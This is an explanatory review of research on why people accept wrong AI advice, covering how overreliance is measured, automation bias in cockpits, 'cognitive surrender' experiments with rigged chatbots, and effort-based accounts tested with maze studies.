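# Why People Over-Rely on AI Advice, and How Decision Design Affects Human-AI Teams

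## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI is the acceptance of AI advice that is wrong. It can occur wherever a program recommends and a person decides, such as when a doctor reads a scan that software has already labelled, a programmer accepts suggested code, or a lawyer files a brief that a chatbot helped to write. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes one such brief, which cited six cases that did not exist. Rejecting advice that is right is called underreliance. Researchers explain these failures in four main ways: people stop thinking once they have an answer, they save effort, they misjudge how good the advice is, or their pay and accountability give them a reason to accept or reject it. To test any of these explanations, researchers must measure how often people accept wrong advice,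 and their methods give very different figures.

Consider someone judging the price of a used car. The screen shows photographs, mileage, registration year, equipment and the asking price, and beside them a verdict from an AI: overpriced. The person must choose between "reasonable" and "overpriced". Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave 240 people this task, with 16 German listings each and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts, who never saw the AI's verdicts, had settled the right answer for each listing. Since the advice is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes. Among the 60 people who saw only the AI's overall verdict, they came out like this:

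| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 67.8% (correct decision) | 32.2% (underreliance) |
| AI is wrong | 56.2% (overreliance) | 43.8% (correct decision) |

Each row adds up to 100%. Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of right recommendations that a person rejects. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Hardly anyone does that every time, but people can still show discernment, which means accepting right advice more often than wrong advice. (Many papers call this discrimination.) These participants showed some discernment, but they accepted right advice only about 12 percentage points more often than wrong advice.

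### The usual experiment

In most studies of overreliance, participants work through a series of cases with known answers, the AI advises on each, and the researchers fix in advance how often it errs. Mishra and colleagues, for example, chose their listings so that GPT-5.1 was right on exactly 75% of them. If researchers don't set the error rate, there may be too few errors to study. With an AI that errs once in twenty cases, a participant who works through 16 cases would see less than one error on average.

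Researchers then count acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, because the same overall acceptance rate can produce very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case. Suppose an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if all their rejections fall on its errors, but only 33.3% if all their rejections fall on its right answers.

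Even the separate count has a flaw when there are only two options, because it includes answers that match the AI's by chance. If a participant judges the cars without seeing the AI's advice, their answer will still match the AI's whenever both are wrong, and the researcher will record an acceptance of wrong advice. A participant who is right on 60% of the listings that the AI gets wrong would show an overreliance of 40%, and one who tosses a coin would show about 50%. The 56.2% in the car study therefore includes an unknown amount of chance agreement, so it cannot be the share of the AI's errors that people adopted because of its advice.

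The problem shrinks as the number of options grows. With four options, the same judge, with 60% accuracy, would match the AI's error about 13% of the time if wrong guesses were spread evenly over the wrong options. With 1,000 options, the chance that a person and an AI both err and pick the same wrong answer approaches zero, as Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability*. Comparing overreliance across studies with different numbers of options is therefore risky, even if they otherwise look similar.

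One fix is to have other people judge the same cases without AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this. Showing people the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over the unaided score on items the AI got right. On items it got wrong, accuracy was 5.3 points above the unaided score, a difference that chance could explain. The paper interprets the gap between these gains as overreliance. A drop below the unaided score on the items the AI got wrong would have been much stronger evidence, but no such drop occurred.

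### Asking for an answer twice

The other repair is to ask each person twice. In this two-step design the participant answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, had 46 people decide in this way whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They followed a scheme that Max Schemmer and colleagues had proposed in 2023, which looks only at cases where exactly one of the two, the person's first answer or the advice, is right:

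- First answer right, advice wrong. The person either keeps the right answer or gives it up. The share kept is called relative self-reliance.
- First answer wrong, advice right. The person either switches to the right answer or stays with the wrong one. The share switched is called relative AI reliance.

A perfect participant would score 1 on both.

The second answer provides evidence of whether the person changed their mind. In the one-step design, a person who would have said "overpriced" anyway can't be distinguished from one whom the AI persuaded. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that, without measuring performance before and after the advice, researchers can't separate reliance from what would have happened anyway. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this distinction into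 their definition of the level of reliance, which is the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer given that it differs from their own. Reliance is undefined when the two answers agree.

The same design works for numerical estimates. Suppose someone first values a car at €10,000, the AI estimates €14,000, and the person's final estimate is €11,000. The person has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate, so the "weight of advice" is 0.25.

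Some studies ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. This method leaves out every case in which wrong advice confirms a wrong first answer, although that confirmation may be what stops a person from checking again. Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study, because people have to think before they see the advice. It is itself a known remedy for overreliance, one of a family of designs called cognitive forcing. The two-step method may therefore underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the AI's advice is on the screen from the start.

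### One behaviour, several figures

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how researchers measure reliance on AI. From 729 search results they kept 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used a procedure with two or more steps. They found three competing sets of terms for the same behaviour. Ten studies used the traditional terms, which are based on comparing the advice with the final answer. Another ten used Schemmer's terms, and two used a third set based on whether the technology dominates the person.

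The vocabularies differ even on basic cases. If a person is wrong at first, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, this is over-reliance in the traditional vocabulary but not a reliance outcome at all in Schemmer's. If a person is wrong at first, receives right advice and switches to it, which is surely the desired result, this is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional vocabulary, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer's and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

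Even researchers who agree on what counts as overreliance may divide by different totals, and so report different rates for the same behavior. Suppose a participant judges 1,000 two-option cases, of which the AI gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Without advice, she is right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. On the 200 cases where the AI is wrong, her first answer is therefore right 120 times and wrong 80 times. After seeing the advice, she switches to the AI's wrong answer in 40 of those 120 cases. She never changes an answer that the AI shares.

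| What the researcher counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice in the final answer (120) | All wrong advice (200) | 60% |
| Right first answers given up (40) | Right first answers that met wrong advice (120) | 33% |
| Right first answers given up (40) | All first answers that differed from the advice (440) | 9% |
| Right first answers given up (40) | All right first answers (600) | 7% |

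The first row is the traditional count. The second is the complement of relative self-reliance. The third is the formula that Raees and Papangelis give for over-reliance in their appendix, and the fourth is the kind of figure that *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports in its study of teams answering questions with AI help. In that study, the AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped. Much of the gap between that 1.7% and the car study's 56.2% comes from how the two figures are calculated.

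According to the review, these figures may not apply beyond novices, because 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly paid online workers. Seven studies also used simulated advice instead of a working AI.

### What a team scores

The two error rates matter because, in a two-option task, they and the AI's accuracy fix how well the person and the AI do together. Call the AI's accuracy *a*, underreliance *u* and overreliance *o*. A final decision can be correct in only two ways. Either the AI is right and the person accepts, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *u*) of cases, or the AI is wrong and the person rejects, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). With two options, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. Hence:

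team accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a person rejects only 5% of its right advice but accepts 80% of its wrong advice. The team scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80, the same as the AI alone. In 100 cases, the person corrects four of the AI's 20 errors but replaces four of its 80 right answers with wrong ones.

To beat the AI, the person has to catch more errors than he or she introduces. That requires (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) to exceed *au*, or, rearranged:

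(1 − *o*) / *u* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The left side is the person's rejection rate for wrong advice divided by their rejection rate for right advice. The right side is the threshold this ratio must exceed, and it rises steeply with the AI's accuracy. The threshold is 3 at 75% accuracy, 4 at 80%, and 19 at 95%. Equivalently, more than half of the advice the person rejects must be wrong, which is harder to achieve with an accurate AI because it gives less wrong advice.

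The people judging cars rejected wrong advice 43.8% of the time and right advice 32.2% of the time. That ratio is about 1.4, well below the 3 they needed to match the AI's accuracy, and they were right 61.8% of the time compared with the AI's 75%. A richer display, with explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, raised their accuracy to 66.9%, but it also raised overreliance from 56.2% to 64.6%. Accuracy rose because participants agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was right three times out of four. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer et al., 2025) works out the general relation between reliance and accuracy, and *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, an earlier paper from the same group, shows that blind adherence can raise accuracy with no gain in discernment. A rise in team accuracy therefore does not prove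 that people have become better at spotting errors.

Two standards are commonly used to judge human-AI teams. A team shows augmentation if the person does better with the AI than without it, and synergy, or complementarity, if the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy is rarer and harder to achieve. Across 106 experiments, teams on average did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

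The formula needs an extra term when there are more than two options, because a person can reject a wrong answer and still pick another wrong one. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 classes, an AI that is right 10% of the time, and two people who can always tell when it is right. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Neither over- or underrelies, but with the AI the first scores 82% and the second 55%.

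Guo and colleagues raise a harder problem for the usual definitions, which can point to underreliance and overreliance in the same case. If the person in the earlier example rejected 10% of right advice instead of 5%, the team would score 76%, less than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. But out of 100 cases, 16 errors would come from accepting wrong advice and only eight from rejecting right advice, so by a plain count the main fault would be overreliance. Guo and colleagues therefore separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They compare real participants with two ideal decision-makers. The first always picks the more promising of the two answers. The second must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did but can choose the best occasions. The gap between the two ideal scores is the loss from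 relying too much or too little. The gap between the second ideal score and the participants' actual score is the loss from poor discernment.

They applied this to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

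### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

When an AI is 95% accurate, the odds that a given recommendation is right are 19 to 1. A person who never has strong enough evidence to overcome those odds does best to accept every recommendation. That person also accepts every wrong one, so their measured overreliance is 100% even though they are following the right policy. Accepting a wrong recommendation can therefore be a reasonable decision.

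Fok and Weld use this point to criticize the standard definition, which they call outcome-graded because it judges a decision by whether the advice later proves right. They describe two loan applications with identical details and the same advice from the AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by the outcome-graded definition it was appropriate to follow the advice in the first case and inappropriate in the second, though no one could have told them apart. They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI, that isn't foolish, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

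They propose grading the strategy instead. Reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the AI can be expected to do better, and rejects it otherwise. This seems right as an account of what a sensible person should do, but it doesn't specify what the expectation should be based on. The AI's track record alone is enough to justify deferring, but never enough for synergy, because a person who relies only on it will make the same choice in every case. Knowledge of the particular case can make synergy possible by helping the person decide when to reject the advice. For example, experienced photographers trust a camera's automatic exposure on most days but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail.

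The outcome-graded count is still useful in experiments because researchers can observe it directly and it shows whether people caught the errors put in front of them. But it is misleading to read it as a count of bad decisions, especially when participants had no way to detect the error.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is what people do with advice, whereas trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Either can occur without the other. A clerk may distrust a system but follow its advice because the job requires it. Ibrahim and colleagues list other reasons to rely on an AI that have little to do with trust, such as saving time or reducing workload.

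In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more, with a correlation of 0.425. Stated reliance thus accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which is too little for a questionnaire to replace a count of decisions. A paper may also report "reliance" without counting decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot and a dashboard for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", which is participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions.

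The behavioural measures are also harder to apply to chatbots. Counting accepted and rejected advice comes from research in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and then decides. This method assumes one recommendation, one decision and a known answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation with a language model often has none of these. The model's responses may include arguments for both options, or be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and their influence can build up over many turns. If a user accepts the model's argument but chooses against its recommendation, it is unclear whether they relied on it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version, whether users open the sources, and whether they reach their goal.

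## The view that people stop thinking once an AI has answered

Some researchers attribute overreliance to a failure to think. In their view, people who accept a wrong recommendation have usually not weighed it at all, because having an answer removed their reason to look for one. The idea is much older than chatbots and comes from research on plant operators and pilots, which still provides some of the best evidence for it.

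### Automation bias

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", an essay about industrial process control. She observed that engineers automate a plant because they think its operators make mistakes, and then leave those operators to watch the machinery and step in when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong, and operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill they need to take over.

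In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied a similar problem in cockpits and called it automation bias. It is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), attribute it to people using automated cues as a shortcut in place of a careful search for information. It produces two kinds of error:

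- An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the machine did not detect it.
- A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or in spite of other evidence.

Commission errors are the clearest form of overreliance. Omission errors are a less obvious case because the machine has recommended nothing, but an operator can treat the absence of an alarm as advice that nothing is wrong.

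Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and had to press the correct button at each of 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

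Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The correct information was on the same screen, and the students knew which source to believe. They also underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Their tracking with the joystick was no better than that of the students without the aid, and they reported working just as hard, which suggests that they were not saving their attention for tracking. The aid still improved their overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others, because it helped with the many events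 that it got right.

This happens to professionals too. Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights. When asked to explain their decisions, some pilots "remembered" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared.

### How an answer could stop thought

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and these differ in how much thinking they leave intact.

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to the first answer they see. A car buyer who first sees an AI's valuation of €14,000 may subtract €1,000 and stop, even if they would have said €10,000 without it. A verdict can have the same effect as a number. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" above a scan may look for signs of pneumonia and pay less attention to anything else. Both people are still thinking, but they start from the AI's answer.

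When monitoring lapses, by contrast, the operator never starts thinking about the case. After checking an aid fifty times and finding no errors, the operator checks less, and then nothing prompts them to look when the aid fails. The omission errors Skitka studied are the clearest example. The usual laboratory format, a long run of similar cases, may itself encourage such lapses.

People may also defer to the machine as an authority. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) compares this with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed an experimenter's orders against their better judgement, and with Solomon Asch's, in which some people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. Deference does not fit well with the idea that people stop thinking, because someone who defers has already formed a view and then sets it aside.

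Finally, a fluent answer may prevent doubt from arising. People tend to check an answer when something about it feels wrong, and a confident, well-written explanation gives them little reason to feel that way. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that access to mostly wrong AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers and nearly doubled people's confidence. There is less evidence that good prose is responsible, and getting any answer at all may be enough to produce the effect. McGrath, Cooper and Duenser (2024), in *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than AI-sourced snippets*, asked people general-knowledge questions and found that they trusted a chatbot's answers no more than the snippets.

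### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School present the most ambitious version of the view in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They start from psychology's familiar division between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In the usual account, an intuitive answer comes first, and people deliberate only if they sense a conflict or feel unsure. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head.

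A well-known puzzle shows how the three might combine. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The right answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

| Route | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Answers "10 cents" |
| Deliberation | Notices that the total would be $1.20 and works out 5 cents |
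| Cognitive offloading | Sets up the equation, asks the AI to solve it and checks the result against the question |
| Cognitive surrender | Glances at the puzzle, asks the AI and gives its answer |
| Autopilot | Passes on the AI's answer without engaging with the puzzle |

In offloading, a person deliberately delegates part of the work but remains in charge of solving the problem and judges the result. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer as their own with almost no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias. They regard automation bias as a set of specific errors and surrender as a broader habit of dependence. They accept that surrender can be reasonable, even optimal, when the AI is more accurate than the person.

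The theory is about how people think, which Shaw and Nave had to infer from their answers. They pooled their three experiments and took the cases in which someone consulted a chatbot that was wrong. They counted a case as surrender if the person followed the chatbot (73.2% of cases), and as offloading if the person rejected its answer and got the puzzle right (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

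These labels don't match the definitions. A participant who works through the chatbot's explanation, misses the flaw and accepts the answer counts as having surrendered, even though they were thinking. One who ignores the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded, even though they delegated nothing. So while the 73.2% is a good measure of how often people followed wrong answers after asking for them, it is a poor measure of how often they stopped thinking.

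The division into fast and slow thinking is also in dispute. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) argues that some of its critical assumptions are poorly conceived, including the idea that intuition and deliberation produce different answers. Some people get puzzles like the bat and ball right by intuition, so rejecting a wrong answer needn't involve slow thought.

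### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

For their first experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 359 people through a university laboratory and gave each seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Like the bat and ball, each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that usually takes some thought. One group of 121 people worked alone. The other 238 had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside every puzzle. They could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers.

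For each puzzle, instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation in both cases. The participants did not know this.

| | Consulted the chatbot | Followed it, if consulted | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 45.8% |
| Chatbot right | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

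Because Shaw and Nave assigned people and answers at random, the differences in accuracy are effects of the chatbot. Compared with working unaided, people's accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* did not show such a drop below the unaided score. The drop means that some people gave wrong answers to puzzles they would have solved alone, rather than merely failing to benefit from the AI.

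They were also unaware of this. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 65.3 without the chatbot and 77.0 with it, a rise of 11.7 points. Accuracy rose only about half as much, from 45.8% to roughly 51%, averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident than those who got fewer.

Some people were more susceptible than others. Shaw and Nave compared participants in units of one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on a trait:

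- For each extra unit of trust in AI, the odds of consulting the chatbot were about 1.6 times as high, and the odds of following a wrong answer about 3.5 times as high.
- For each extra unit of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, the odds of following a wrong answer were about three-quarters lower.
- People who like effortful thought consulted the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, though, they were not reliably less likely to follow it.
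- People who dislike leaving a question open did not consult the chatbot more, but they followed it more when they did.

The finding about effortful thought best supports the idea of surrender. It suggests that enjoying such thought makes people less likely to ask the AI, but does little to protect them from a wrong answer once they have it. The finding may not be solid, however, because in the pooled data from all three experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thought did resist wrong answers more.

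The 79.8% figure, like the overreliance rate in the car study, includes people who would have given the same wrong answer without the AI. There were probably many of them, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and the group without a chatbot got more than half of its answers wrong.

The table allows a rough estimate of how many. If the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, which fits the results of Shaw and Nave's second experiment, then the whole loss of 14.3 points came from the 52.8% of cases in which people consulted it. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives about 27 right answers lost for every 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot. People gave the chatbot's answer in about 80 of those 100 consultations, so in the other 53 or so they would have been wrong without any help.

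### Whether the label "AI" is enough

If people defer to machines as authorities, the word "AI" alone should make them more compliant. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested this with a trust game played for money. According to an account of the design by Schreck and colleagues, one player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a partner. The experimenters triple whatever the partner receives, and the partner then keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over €10 gets back either €15 or nothing, so handing it over gains money on average only if the chance of repayment is above two in three.

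Players could see how their partner had behaved in earlier rounds. In one round they also received advice, which the experimenters attributed to either an expert or an AI. To judge whether the advice was counterintuitive, the experimenters asked players for their own view and looked at what a control group did without advice. Since players received advice only once, they had no chance to learn that the adviser was reliable.

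Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it, even when it contradicted the partner's record and their own assessment. This often cost them money and harmed other people too. No one could know in advance whether a partner would pay, so "overreliance" has a slightly different meaning here. It refers to following advice against one's own judgement, whether or not the advice turns out to be wrong. This definition is better suited to testing how deference works.

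The result fitted *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which found in six experiments that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026) ran a simplified version of the game with 71 people and found no difference between advice attributed to ChatGPT and advice attributed to another participant. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the study is a bachelor's thesis, nearly all the participants were students, and there were fewer of them than the planned 104.

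Larger bodies of evidence suggest otherwise. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) which found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it. The preference was weaker when the decision mattered less to them personally. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two studies with 2,280 participants, who rated identical medical advice as less reliable when they believed an AI had been involved.

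These results don't refute Klingbeil and colleagues, because rating advice is different from following it, and a medical question is different from a game about money. But they do make it unlikely that people generally follow advice just because it is labeled "AI". People seem to defer to AI in some settings and distrust it in others.

### Not thinking, or choosing not to think

Shaw and Nave's participants did some thinking of their own. They left the chatbot closed on nearly half the puzzles. When they did consult it, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and only 7.3% of its right ones. They were poor at telling the two apart, but had some ability to do so, whereas someone who copied every answer unread would have rejected none. Participants with higher fluid intelligence also followed wrong answers less often, which would not be expected if no one had examined the chatbot's answers.

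A defender of the view can fairly reply that surrender is only a tendency, and that accepting four in five wrong answers is a lot. But people who fail to think and people who decide not to bother would produce the same figures. Copying was also not a bad policy in this experiment. The chatbot was right about half the time, so a participant who copied all its answers would have scored about 50%, a little better than the 45.8% that people managed alone. Participants didn't know those odds, but anyone who had used chatbots before could reasonably have expected the chatbot to be right much more often. Levy (2022) argues in *What does the CRT measure?* that even without an AI, low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test may result from rational processes.

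Several findings suggest that people can start thinking again when they have a reason to. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to spot lies in transcripts from a game show. Advice from a poor AI made them perform worse than they did unaided, but they recovered once they learned how poor it was. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets students' use of AI on mathematics problems as cognitive surrender on a large scale, but the students behaved differently under supervision, which suggests that they were making a choice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, bonuses combined with feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers.

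None of this settles the matter, because a bonus or a supervisor can work in two ways. It can make checking worthwhile for someone who had decided against it, or remind someone who hadn't thought of it. Shaw and Nave favour the reminder explanation. The effect of difficulty is just as ambiguous. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (2024) found that people relied on AI appropriately when decisions took little mental effort and overrelied when they took a lot. They may have overrelied because they couldn't keep up or because they didn't want to make the effort.

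The rise in confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiment favours surrender only if participants had no good reason to trust the chatbot. People who knowingly skip a check should know that their answer is unchecked, so their confidence should not rise. But someone who believes that the chatbot is nearly always right can skip the check on purpose and still feel sure.

It is harder to argue that Skitka's students were making a sensible choice when they ignored the gauges. They thought the aid was wrong almost one time in five, they knew the gauges were always right, and ignoring the gauges did not measurably improve their performance on the joystick task. But looking at a gauge still takes a moment, and Skitka did not vary how long it took. To find out whether people are choosing not to check, researchers have to vary the time or effort checking takes and see whether people check more when it takes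 less.

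## The view that following the AI is a choice to save effort

Checking a recommendation takes time and concentration, and it improves the result only if the AI is wrong and the person notices. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that at least some overreliance arises because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept the advice when the gain looks too small. If so, people should check more when checking gets easier or when a right answer is worth more.

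### When checking pays

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, and let *s* be the stake, meaning how much more a right answer is worth to the person than a wrong one. Let *q* be the chance that a person who checks wrong advice catches the error and puts it right. Finally, let *c* be the verification cost, which is the time and mental effort needed to check whether a recommendation is right, in the same units as the stake. Checking pays when

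(1 − *a*) × *q* × *s* > *c*

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a person who checks its answers catches 90% of the errors. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents. If it earns 1 cent, checking is worth 0.18 cents. A person who values the effort of checking at 3 cents will check when a right answer earns 50 cents but not when it earns 1 cent. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, checking a 50-cent answer is worth 2.25 cents, so the same person will stop checking the more accurate AI unless the pay also rises enough to justify the effort.

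The rule is a little too kind to checking, because it assumes that people who check right advice always go on to accept it. If they wrongly reject it with probability *r*, they lose *a* × *r* × *s* on average, and checking pays only when

[(1 − *a*) × *q* − *a* × *r*] × *s* > *c*

With *r* at 10%, the 9 cents in the example shrink to 5.

The chance *q* also combines two abilities: noticing an error and then being able to solve the problem. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) separates them in a simulation of people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Someone who notices 90% of errors but can solve only half of those problems corrects 45% of all errors. In this model, harder tasks lower both chances and make checking take more effort, so people have less reason to check.

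The effort needed to check an AI's answer depends on the user's circumstances as well as the task. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists some everyday obstacles, including unreliable internet, paywalls, a lack of local reference sources and the price of mobile data. A student without a university library login may be unable to read a paywalled source that a student with one could check in seconds.

Skitka's students followed the aid without looking at the gauges, which is hard to justify under this rule. They estimated that the aid was wrong about 18% of the time, so looking was worthwhile as long as a correct response was worth more than the effort of about six glances at a gauge.

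### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in a pilot. When it was wrong, any path it displayed went through a wall. The researchers never told participants how accurate the AI was and gave feedback only during training, to keep changes in trust from affecting the results.

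The first study, with 340 people, used easy mazes 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 squares wide and hard ones 50 squares wide. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. As Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted, participants who saw only the suggestion overrelied on the AI more on medium mazes than on easy ones. They had also correctly predicted that the highlighted path would make no measurable difference on easy mazes, where there was little work to save, but would reduce overreliance on hard ones.

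Two of their other predictions failed. They expected the highlighted path to help on medium mazes too, but the estimated benefit was small enough to be due to chance. They also expected the benefit on hard mazes to depend on how much a person likes effortful thought, but found no evidence that it did. They suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much work, and that the hard ones were so hard that even people who enjoy thinking gave up. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. Without an independent measure of how hard a maze must be for the path to help, the account can fit a success or a failure at almost any level of difficulty.

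In the second study, the researchers gave 170 new participants the AI's path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which is about as tedious to follow as solving the maze. On both medium and hard mazes, these people accepted wrong advice more often than those who had seen the highlighted path, and about as often as those who had seen no path. The account predicts this result if an explanation helps only by making the advice easier to check. But the people who saw highlighted paths came from the first study, so the researchers had not assigned participants to the two displays at random, which weakens the comparison.

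The displays in the third study were designed to make errors on hard mazes impossible to miss. In one, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it turned blue from that point on. Overreliance among people who saw the blue path was 0%. But there were only 15 of them (and 16 who saw the path that stopped), and each met about three wrong suggestions. Even if one person in ten would miss such errors, a group of 15 would include no such person about a fifth of the time. The display is also unrealistic, because a program that can detect that its path has crossed a wall can look for another path and doesn't need a person to reject the answer.

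In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the bonus was 50 cents. The worked example above may explain why. If they could catch 90% of errors, checking was worth 9 cents at the higher bonus and 0.18 cents at the lower. At the studies' base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 9 cents pays for 27 seconds of work and 0.18 cents pays for about half a second, which is too short to check a maze 50 squares wide.

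The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the first three studies, so some people must have looked at it, even though those studies paid no bonus and, by that arithmetic, nobody should have checked anything. They may have wanted to be right for its own sake or worried about their standing on the platform, and a few said they enjoyed the mazes. Such motives can reasonably count as part of the stake. But researchers can't directly observe the stake or the effort of checking, so they can always adjust one or the other to fit what people did. The account therefore predicts the direction of a change much better than the amount of checking.

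The fifth study tried to measure how much money people would give up to avoid effort. Its 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The offer for the explained version started at 50 credits, fell each time a participant took it and rose each time they refused, so after five choices it was close to the amount at which they had no preference. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written one. On medium mazes, 19 credits were worth just under 2 cents. The sums are tiny, but they show that people will give up money to avoid effort, and will give up more when it saves them more effort.

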